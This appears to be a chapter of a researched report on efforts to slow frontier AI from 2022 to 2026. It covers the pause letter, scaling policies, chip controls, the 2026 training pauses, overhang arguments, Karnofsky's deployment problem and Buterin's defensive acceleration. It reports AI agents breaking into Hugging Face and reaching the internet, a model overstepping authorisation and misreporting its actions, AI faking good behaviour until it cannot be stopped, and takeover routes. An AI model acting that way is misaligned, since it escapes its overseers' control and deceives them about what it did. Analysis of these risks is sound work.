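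The same payoffs give two thresholds for *d*, the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*d*, so it beats holding back only when *d* is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, you lose 1 + 10*d* by building and 10 by holding back, so building is better until *d* reaches 90 percent. Below 45 percent the game is an ordinary arms race, and above 90 percent nobody should build. Grace said that she had made up the payoffs and that, for instance, the real loss from extinction is not ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss would lower the first threshold but leave the second at 90 percent, because once the other player builds, the risk of disaster is the same whatever you do.

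A more elaborate model let each player divide its effort between safety and speed. Grace considered a case that seems to favor racing, in which unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and the opponent is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety leaves you no chance of finishing first, but it is still your best choice in the model, because half of your safety work also protects the opponent's AI, and a rival winning with some safety is better than you winning with none. That could change if the opponent ignored your safety research. Grace thought the model was flawed but better than the intuitions people usually relied on.

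Grace thought even a year or two would be valuable. She counted the extra time for everybody, whereas Larsen and his co-authors had counted it for alignment researchers. One year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to be useful. Relations between countries can improve in that time, and public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 as COVID-19 spread. People who became worried during a one-year delay might then support a longer one.

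She also believed that persuading people was easier than alignment researchers thought. In surveys, the typical machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and strangers she spoke to, including taxi drivers and a make-up artist, often needed little convincing. She guessed that persuading the ten most important laboratory leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown, but had little evidence for this. Some people feared alienating AI researchers, but she replied that most researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that many people outside the AI safety community could argue for caution without damaging that community's friendships with researchers.

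Unlike Habryka, Grace was not much worried about ignorant regulation, because badly designed rules often slow things down, whereas speeding up a particular kind of research requires understanding it. The two were judging rules by different goals. A clumsy law could delay AGI and still make the systems harder to understand, or hold back careful companies more than careless ones.

Grace also saw reasons to let AI advance quickly for now. Steady, rapid progress might keep one group from suddenly pulling far ahead, and it might be better to save the limited ability to slow AI until it is close to being dangerous. She thought these arguments could go either way. She guessed that some near-term efforts to slow AI would be a good idea, but she mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the option without examining it.

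## Whether efforts to slow frontier AI bought any time, 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2022, the argument over buying time rested on guesses. Larsen and colleagues expected persuasion and evaluations to slow the laboratories, while Habryka expected such efforts to bring AGI sooner. Since then people have tried an open letter, company promises, a state law and, in 2026, pauses in training.

### What would count as time bought

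AI companies build a large model in stages, and a delay at each stage leaves different evidence. In pretraining, the most expensive stage, the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The company then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for succeeding at tasks, and finally tests and releases it.

A company that starts a training run later than planned delays the new model and any later models that the new one would have helped build. Holding back a finished model delays progress less, because the company's own researchers can still use it. Withholding it mainly slows rivals, who would have copied the model or hurried to match it. If enough companies slow down for long enough, the best scores on tests of AI ability should rise more slowly than before.

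All of this evidence needs to be compared with what would have happened anyway. If a company spends seven months on safety tests between training a model and releasing it, but would have spent five months preparing the product regardless, the tests bought two months. Outsiders rarely see the original schedule, and the company has an incentive to describe ordinary delays as caution.

### GPT-4 and the open letter

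Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the commercial race began. If releasing Claude earlier would have started the same race, Anthropic's decision delayed it by about half a year.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, and said it had spent more than six months of that period making the model safer. But it launched ChatGPT, with a weaker model, in the middle of those months, and Microsoft's search engine Bing was already using an early version of GPT-4 in February. According to the system card, the document in which OpenAI described GPT-4's risks, expert forecasters it consulted predicted that the release would speed up competitors less if OpenAI waited another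 six months and publicised the model less, but OpenAI did not delay the release further.

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

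No laboratory announced that it would comply with the letter. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its next model, Gemini, and released it that December. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version of Gemini used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he gave no sign that the letter calling for a pause had changed OpenAI's schedule. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Someone counting training runs that began late might still credit this one to the letter.

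The letter may have had more effect on politics. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before the letter appeared, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

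### Promises to pause

Larsen and his co-authors had hoped that safety standards would spread from one laboratory to the next, and in 2023 they began to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In December OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which ruled out further development of a model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

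For almost three years no company announced a pause in training under these policies. The policies could still have had an effect, since a company that expects to reach a limit has a reason to prepare. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It turned on the stricter safeguards its policy required and released the model the same day. The policy probably made the model safer, but there is no sign that it delayed the release.

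In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy could therefore at best make Anthropic use up its lead. This is close to Stein-Perlman's view that a careful laboratory achieves little by stopping alone. It also means that the policy is weakest in a close race, when developers have the least time for safety.

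In August, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to switch positions on pausing. On the 14th, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip".

### A vetoed law and a chip ban

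Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have made some of these promises compulsory. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that rules based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

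Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, so it bought no time directly. Even if he had signed it, it would have delayed a model only when the developer could not meet its standard, and companies might have met it without slowing down. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require any delay.

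US controls on chip exports to China affected the race far more. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China's armed forces and surveillance agencies, and it tightened the rules a year later. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money.

DeepSeek built a strong model with about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 US export controls. By November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, estimated that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Without the controls the gap might have been smaller, or Chinese companies might have been held back anyway by having less money to spend, and there is no way to observe what they would have done with free access to chips.

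If the chip export controls worked, they mostly gave American companies more lead time over Chinese ones, which helps safety only if the American companies use some of it to go slowly. The controls do not delay the first dangerous system, which would probably be American. They could even speed it up, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China can go to American companies when supplies are short.

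### The trend lines

The combined effect of these efforts should show in the abilities of the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, 12 between o1 and GPT-5, and 16 between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth was about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Around that time, companies were starting to use much more reinforcement learning to make models reason step by step.

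METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 percent success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and other groups have since estimated a doubling time of about four months, which is still faster than the rate since 2019.

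Neither measure shows a slowdown after the letter, the company policies or the export controls. This is good evidence that nobody delayed the field by a year, which would have left the best score about 15 points below its trend. But it is little evidence against short delays. A six-week delay would have left the score less than two points below trend, and a single new model often raises it by more than that. The trends also cannot show how fast AI would have advanced if nobody had tried to slow it.

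A company that keeps its best models to itself can also make AI progress look slower than it is. From August to October 2026 a METR team examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the team found scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate had not changed. If companies hold back more releases, a slowdown among public models will not prove that AI is advancing more slowly.

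METR's result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. It also notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still collecting its data.

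METR's figure can be used to gauge the delay that Anthropic announced at the end of November. At twice the old rate, losing six weeks of work means losing about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate. Over the previous year, the faster rate had given the company about 52 extra weeks of progress, measured the same way. Even a complete six-week halt would therefore undo less than a quarter of that gain, and Anthropic did not halt completely.

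### Whether concern about safety sped AI up

People worried about AI also helped build the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Musk and Altman started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control the technology. In 2021 a group led by Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, with money from investors worried about AI risk. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He was partly teasing, but he gave DeepMind's funding and the decision to start OpenAI as examples.

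Some alignment research also had commercial uses. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow instructions, and it became an important part of ChatGPT.

Defenders reply that others would have built these systems soon afterwards. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation, and Google had plenty of money and chips. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that his method, RLHF, had sped up AI development only modestly, because companies would have found other ways to make language models useful. Defenders can also argue that safety-minded founders changed how AI companies compete, and that without them there might have been no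 policies with risk thresholds and no METR team inside Anthropic.

Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He calls this strategy a race to the top. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies that a company can do this without being in the lead. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that by racing for the lead, Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

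How much all this sped up AI depends on what Google and others would have done, which nobody can observe. If the commenter quoted earlier is right that, without OpenAI, perhaps nobody would have scaled up language models for years, then concern about safety sped AI up by far more than any pause since has slowed it. If Google would have done it a few months later, the speedup was small, though even three months would be longer than any of the training pauses of 2026.

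### The overhang argument

Christiano also thought that holding his method back would have led people to underestimate language models for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. This is a version of the overhang argument, that a pause lets unused resources build up and developers catch up quickly when it ends. Altman made the argument about compute in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), where he preferred AGI to come sooner and develop gradually, partly because there would be fewer spare chips for a sudden jump.

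Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, and a company pauses large runs for six months but keeps buying chips. When the pause ends, it can start a run twice the size of its last one, which is as large as it would have been without the pause. It can also use whatever its researchers learned from smaller experiments during the pause. Much of the delay could disappear within months.

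Catching up can also shorten end time, as Stein-Perlman had warned. In the earlier example, if developer A pauses from month 30 to month 36 and then catches up completely by month 60, it has to fit 30 months of progress into 24. It works 1.25 times as fast, so the last twelve months of progress, when strong AI can help, take only 9.6 months. The arrival date is unchanged, but A has 2.4 fewer months of end time.

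The argument is weaker against a pause just below the dangerous level, because all of A's waiting then comes before the dangerous system and any catching up comes after it. The argument also assumes that everything except training continues. A policy that limited the supply of chips as well would leave less hardware for catching up. Altman's company has instead tried since 2023 to obtain as many chips as it can.

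METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. If each model helps build the next, a company that trains a model six weeks late also gets that model's help six weeks late. It may never recover all of that time, however many chips it has bought. This makes a pause more effective in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, when models contributed little to AI research.

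There was no clean test between 2023 and 2026 of whether efforts to slow frontier AI bought any time. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 never took place, and the pauses in 2026 were short and covered only part of each company's work.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did begin to stop and wait in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

| What the company held back | How long | Reason it gave |
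|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks, announced 18 August | the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | the same |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, until 1 October | an agent in training reached the internet |
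| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | no end date announced with the decision | the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | a higher standard of security and alignment |

The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, led to the first of OpenAI's pauses. The company immediately stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, and let each kind of work resume once it had been secured. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product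 work continued.

Astra had no part in the break-in. Tests suggested that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, and on 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Astra came out 27 days later, so the announced slowdown delayed its release by at most 27 days, and possibly by much less, since OpenAI had not published a release date.

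This resembles the outcome that Larsen and his co-authors hoped for in 2022, except that they imagined several laboratories slowing down, perhaps for years. OpenAI waited for weeks, and then its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic did pause some of its training in August, as Kahn noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), but it had disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July.

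The changes OpenAI kept after restarting may matter more than the pause. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models use tools, and this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models. If measures like this slowed the company's overall progress by 5 percent (an invented figure), it would lose about two and a half weeks every year, more than it lost to the August pause.

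Tighter security did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused work with its most capable models until 1 October. It set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found holes in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without any internet access. AI labor helped to shorten this pause by finding the flaws that OpenAI had to fix before it could restart.

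OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI could still study the model and use what it learned to train a successor, so the delay to customers may be much longer than the delay to research.

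OpenAI attributed all four decisions to incidents and test results. Advocacy may have had an indirect effect. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework when people concerned about safety were pressing laboratories to set thresholds for stronger safeguards, and the framework required such safeguards for a model with Astra's abilities. Without those rules, OpenAI might have fixed the security holes and continued with Astra on schedule. But the framework had existed since 2023, and the first pause came only after a public break-in.

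Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for time bought before anything went wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong repost, includes Amodei's statement that the delay was not a response to any incident. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft and to improve alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei also said that he would extend the delay if the work had not gone well enough by January. Smaller-scale research continues, and he expects it to make up part of the lost time.

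A LessWrong reader called Archimedes asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. METR's report gives this suspicion some support, because Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. Another reader replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be too risky, because an employee would probably expose it.

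*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October. The post treats this as somewhat reassuring, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the prospectus presented the delay as a business risk, five weeks before the essay presented it as a safety measure. Anthropic also released new versions of its models on 9 November, so customers saw no interruption.

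If Anthropic's six-week delay is real, it postpones the first dangerous system by at most Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival, and not at all if someone else was going to build that system first. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI had resumed its own training a month before Anthropic's delay began.

Anthropic has also begun an experiment that would slow the use of AI in building AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it immediately for safety and security work. The rule could delay each generation by up to two weeks if the new model would have been useful right away. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay mentions no outside check on which jobs used the model during those days. Anthropic has promised to let independent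 evaluators work inside the company. If they had access to its computing logs, they could check both compliance with this rule and the date on which pretraining begins.

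## Protection instead of a halt: hardening and defensive acceleration, 2022 to early 2025

A company that pauses gains time only until a less careful rival catches up. In late 2022, some people who worried about such rivals began to ask how the world could survive their mistakes, since stopping them looked so difficult. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the harm an AI system can do depends partly on the world around it. If hospitals, banks and power stations are harder to attack, an AI has to be more capable before it can cause a catastrophe.

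In the example of developers A and B, suppose protection raises the dangerous level by an amount that takes every developer six months to cover (another invented figure). A then reaches it in month 66 and B in month 72. Nobody has slowed down or signed an agreement. A still has its six-month lead, and it has 18 months with strong AI before reaching the dangerous level instead of 12.

### The deployment problem

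Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked what a careful company should do when it is about to build extremely powerful AI. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) called this the deployment problem. The company may cause a catastrophe if it hurries, but if it waits, someone less careful may cause one instead. Even if its own systems are powerful and safe, others may go on building unsafe ones. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine is big enough to endanger all the racers.

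Karnofsky hoped that careful developers and governments would together always have enough power to contain the careless ones. They could do this by preventing anyone from using a misaligned system, which was the pivotal act's only aim, or by keeping such a system from doing catastrophic damage once somebody had used it.

He considered Magma, the same imaginary company that Redwood Research later used. Magma expects to build AI that could transform the world within a year, and it has six months to two years before anyone else could use something comparable. He added an imaginary international agency, either a private nonprofit or a body backed by a treaty, that tracks such projects and tries to get dangerous ones shut down. He assumed that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other, which makes the problem much easier.

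Until Magma has a system it can trust, it works mainly on alignment and on security against both thieves and its own AI. It looks for deals with competitors, including mergers, so they have less reason to race. It publishes what it learns about the dangers, but shares anything that would speed up AI only with developers it considers careful.

Once Magma has AI that is both powerful and reliably aligned, it can use the AI for protection:

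- **Alignment.** The AI helps to align Magma's next system and develops safety methods that are cheap enough for other companies to adopt.
- **Hardening.** The AI finds and repairs security holes that a misaligned system could exploit, and Magma sells or gives away the repairs. If safe AI systems are also doing most of the world's paid work, a rogue one will find it harder to earn money or gain allies. This is close to Christiano's idea of using up the "free energy".
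- **Monitoring.** The AI searches for signs of rogue systems and helps the agency check whether companies are following safety rules.
- **Deterrence.** Countries that refuse inspections could lose access to Magma's products. Governments could also threaten sanctions or worse, and would have better evidence of who was breaking the rules.

Karnofsky thought that even partial monitoring could buy time. Magma would use that time to improve its systems and spread its safety methods until there was little risk of anyone releasing a misaligned AI. Governments would keep ruling the same populations, since he left any improvement in how the world is run to the world as a whole.

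The plan still requires Magma to stay ahead by building stronger and stronger systems and aligning each one. Its progress may also push others to hurry. Mowshowitz later made the same complaint about Anthropic.

Karnofsky also worried that Magma might wrongly trust its AI. If developers punish an AI for behaving badly, it may learn to behave well only while they can still stop it. He called this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to predict how people will treat you once they have power over you from how they treat you before. Developers are also likely to think that their own systems are safer than everyone else's. Even if safety took only 10 percent more effort, which was enough to erase A's whole lead in the earlier example, he expected some of the many companies in the race to skip it.

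Protection could also fail because attack is easier than defense. Safe systems might have several times the resources of dangerous ones and still be unable to prevent a catastrophe. In that case, Karnofsky thought governments should suppress dangerous projects by whatever means were necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. As a last resort, he could imagine Magma using an AI that might well be misaligned if others were about to use something worse. He left decisions about force mostly to governments, which partly answers Critch's objection to AI companies planning attacks.

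### The order in which inventions arrive

The idea of building protection before building the danger is older than the debate over pivotal acts. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, warned that rapid technological progress might be bringing humanity to a critical phase. He proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently ban a useful technology worldwide, but thought people could influence the order in which inventions arrived, for example by working on vaccines and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

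If a new weapon is two years away and the defence against it is three years away, the world will be unprotected for a year. Finishing the defence a year early would close the gap, and so would delaying the weapon by a year. Slowing all research by 10 percent would lengthen the gap to about 13 months, because it would delay the defence by more than it delayed the weapon. So people who want to protect the world by slowing research have to be selective about what they slow down.

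The principle doesn't always favour delaying AI. Bostrom thought it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology but would itself be made little safer by it.

### Buterin's four areas of defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the principle into a broader programme in *My techno-optimism*. He published the essay in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology and soon after OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman. Some technologists had begun to call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, because they wanted progress of every kind to go faster. Buterin agreed with them about most technologies, and thought even a decade of delay usually does enormous harm. But he thought AI was different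 because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes humans.

He called his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, described it as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin divided defence into four areas:

- **Large-scale physical defence.** Buterin thought most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he valued ways of living that do not depend on distant suppliers. Satellite internet, for instance, had helped to keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion.
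- **Biological defence.** Clean indoor air, early detection and quick local production of vaccines would stop many outbreaks. Buterin wanted people everywhere to have a vaccine or similar protection within a month of a pandemic's start.
- **Cyber defence.** Secure chips in phones and browsers that isolate one program from another make computers harder to attack. Anyone who can break into the right digital wallets can anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Most of it has stayed where it is for over a decade, which Buterin took as a sign that good security is possible.
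- **Information defence.** This covers cases such as misinformation, in which reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin liked Community Notes, a system on Twitter that shows a correction only if users from different political sides find it helpful.

### Why decentralisation matters to him

A world government could also protect people from dangerous technology by watching everybody. Buterin thought many plans to save the world give a small group extreme power and hope the group will use it wisely. He noted that OpenAI could serve more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and feared that similar methods would let a few hundred people, or even five, control a country. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but robots would remove that check. A dictator with enough AI surveillance might never lose power.

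He argued that good defences reduce the need for such a ruler. Switzerland can leave much of its government to its cantons partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. Similarly, if computers are secure, the police have less reason to read everyone's messages to find hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to confine people to their homes.

Buterin therefore disliked both the pivotal act and a proposal for a single multinational body that would build advanced AI. In a set of small online polls, he asked people whether they would rather have one group monopolise AI with a ten-year head start, or delay AI by ten years for everyone. He varied the group, which might be a company, a government or an international body. Most people chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. His respondents are not typical of the public, and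 their votes had no consequences. But the results suggest that a plan to buy time by giving one group control of AI would be unpopular even among people who like technology.

He also doubted that a balance of power among many competing AIs would last. Ethereum's developers had tried to keep any one program from running most of the network, and it took them years of deliberate effort to cut the largest program's share from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. If AIs can improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

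Some people have since adopted only part of the idea. Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies, launched def/acc, a programme for defensive technology. Others call themselves d/acc because they want AI to be decentralised, but show little interest in defence. Buterin argued that the second approach might prevent a dictatorship for a while, but that constant attacks would eventually make people accept a protector, who would then stay in power.

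### An outbreak and a superintelligence

Buterin's sequel, *d/acc* (2025), describes a hypothetical new virus in 2042. Laboratories sequence it, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because filters already clean the air in most buildings. Then about 60 percent start wearing a mask when their tester beeps and staying home if infected. Two months later the virus is gone, although in the 2020s it might have been five times worse than COVID-19.

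The outcome depends on how many people each infected person infects. Suppose that number is normally three, filters halve it, and the 60 percent who follow the advice each infect 80 percent fewer people. The average then falls to 0.78 (3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8)). Over ten rounds of infection, new cases per round fall from a thousand to about 80. Without these measures, they would grow to 59 million.

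Defence is easier than attack in this scenario because it works even if four people in ten ignore the advice, and the filters work against viruses that nobody has seen before. The filters are also useless as weapons. But the scenario is fictional, and Buterin chose an airborne virus that his sensors can detect. Someone who designed a disease to defeat these measures might choose one that spreads by another route or causes no symptoms for months.

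Defence has much worse prospects against a single misaligned superintelligence. Buterin proposed a defence against each of three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking into computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. But an AI far more capable than any other would need only one method to work, and it could use one that nobody had listed. It could also behave well for years, until people had put it in charge of the filters and the security software.

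Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that whether any one AI gets that far ahead depends on the shape of the growth curve. If every AI improves at the same exponential rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If the growth rate rises as AI gets better, the ratio grows. As an invented example, suppose that the ability of one AI, A, is proportional to 1 ÷ (12 − *t*), where *t* is the time in months, and that another, B, follows the same curve six months later. A begins 1.5 times as capable as B. After nine months it is three times as capable, and after eleven months seven times. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden discovery, uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over.

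Hardening would still delay such an AI, but perhaps not for long. Suppose good defences force an AI to become eight times as capable before it can win. That takes three doublings, which would be 18 months if capability doubles every six months, but only six weeks if it doubles every two weeks. The case for hardening therefore depends heavily on whether there will be a long period in which many AI systems are of similar strength, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Karnofsky's plan also depends on such a period, because Magma's safe systems can only protect people from dangerous ones that they can roughly match.

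Buterin had already admitted in 2023 that better defences would not be enough. He expected that somebody would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that no group of humans using tools with their hands could compete with it. His long-term answer was for people to merge with AI, starting with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps ending with minds that run as software. This would take a great deal of research, and if superintelligence is only a few years away, very few people would have merged with AI by then.

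### Technologies that serve both sides

Critics of defensive acceleration object that many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds security holes helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The agents that OpenAI used to test its own defences in 2026 could also have helped criminals break in. Research into how viruses spread can lead to vaccines, but also to more dangerous viruses.

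Buterin granted that people will never perfectly sort technologies into defensive and offensive, but he thought the principle was still worth keeping. He noted that people find freedom a useful idea even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce or increase it. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects d/acc because a few technologies are hard to classify. It is less convincing for AI, because many of the most useful capabilities are hard to classify. An AI that becomes better at science or programming in general becomes better at both defence and attack.

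Even so, defenders can benefit from a technology that serves both sides if they get it first. This is why Karnofsky wanted careful developers to share some information selectively. A head start helps only if defenders act quickly. If they get a program three months before attackers do, but hospitals take six months to install the repairs, the hospitals are exposed for three months. Attackers may also learn from the repairs where the weaknesses are.

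Defensive measures can also be hard to fund because they benefit people who don't pay for them. A company that cleans the air in its offices, for example, protects many people who will never pay it. Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund projects of this kind. He also proposed making the owners of computers and other equipment legally liable if an AI takes over the equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give owners a reason to secure their machines in advance. But liability is a weak incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because the most extreme would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, and the damage from the others would be far more than any owner could pay.

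### Whether defence would arrive in time

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who worked on AI safety. They said his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but AGI looked about three years away, with superintelligence perhaps three years after that. They argued that nobody could rebuild the world's hospitals and computer networks that quickly, so the world would also need to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific way to do this.

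He was wary of ordinary regulation. The cost threshold in SB 1047, for example, was already proving fragile, because DeepSeek had just reported training a very good model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he thought were the most likely to build a catastrophic AI. He preferred to start with legal liability, but described a stronger measure in case liability was not enough.

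The proposed "soft pause" would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a small secure chip in all industrial AI hardware, which would run only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no connection to the military. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so it would be impractical to keep one country's data centres running while shutting down everyone else's. Inspectors would check a random sample of hardware. Ordinary laptops and phones would be exempt, which is one reason the target is not 100 percent.

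Buterin thought the ability to impose a soft pause would do little harm to developers until somebody used it. He preferred this approach to a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race ahead and then force China to accept limits, because a soft pause would restrict everyone equally.

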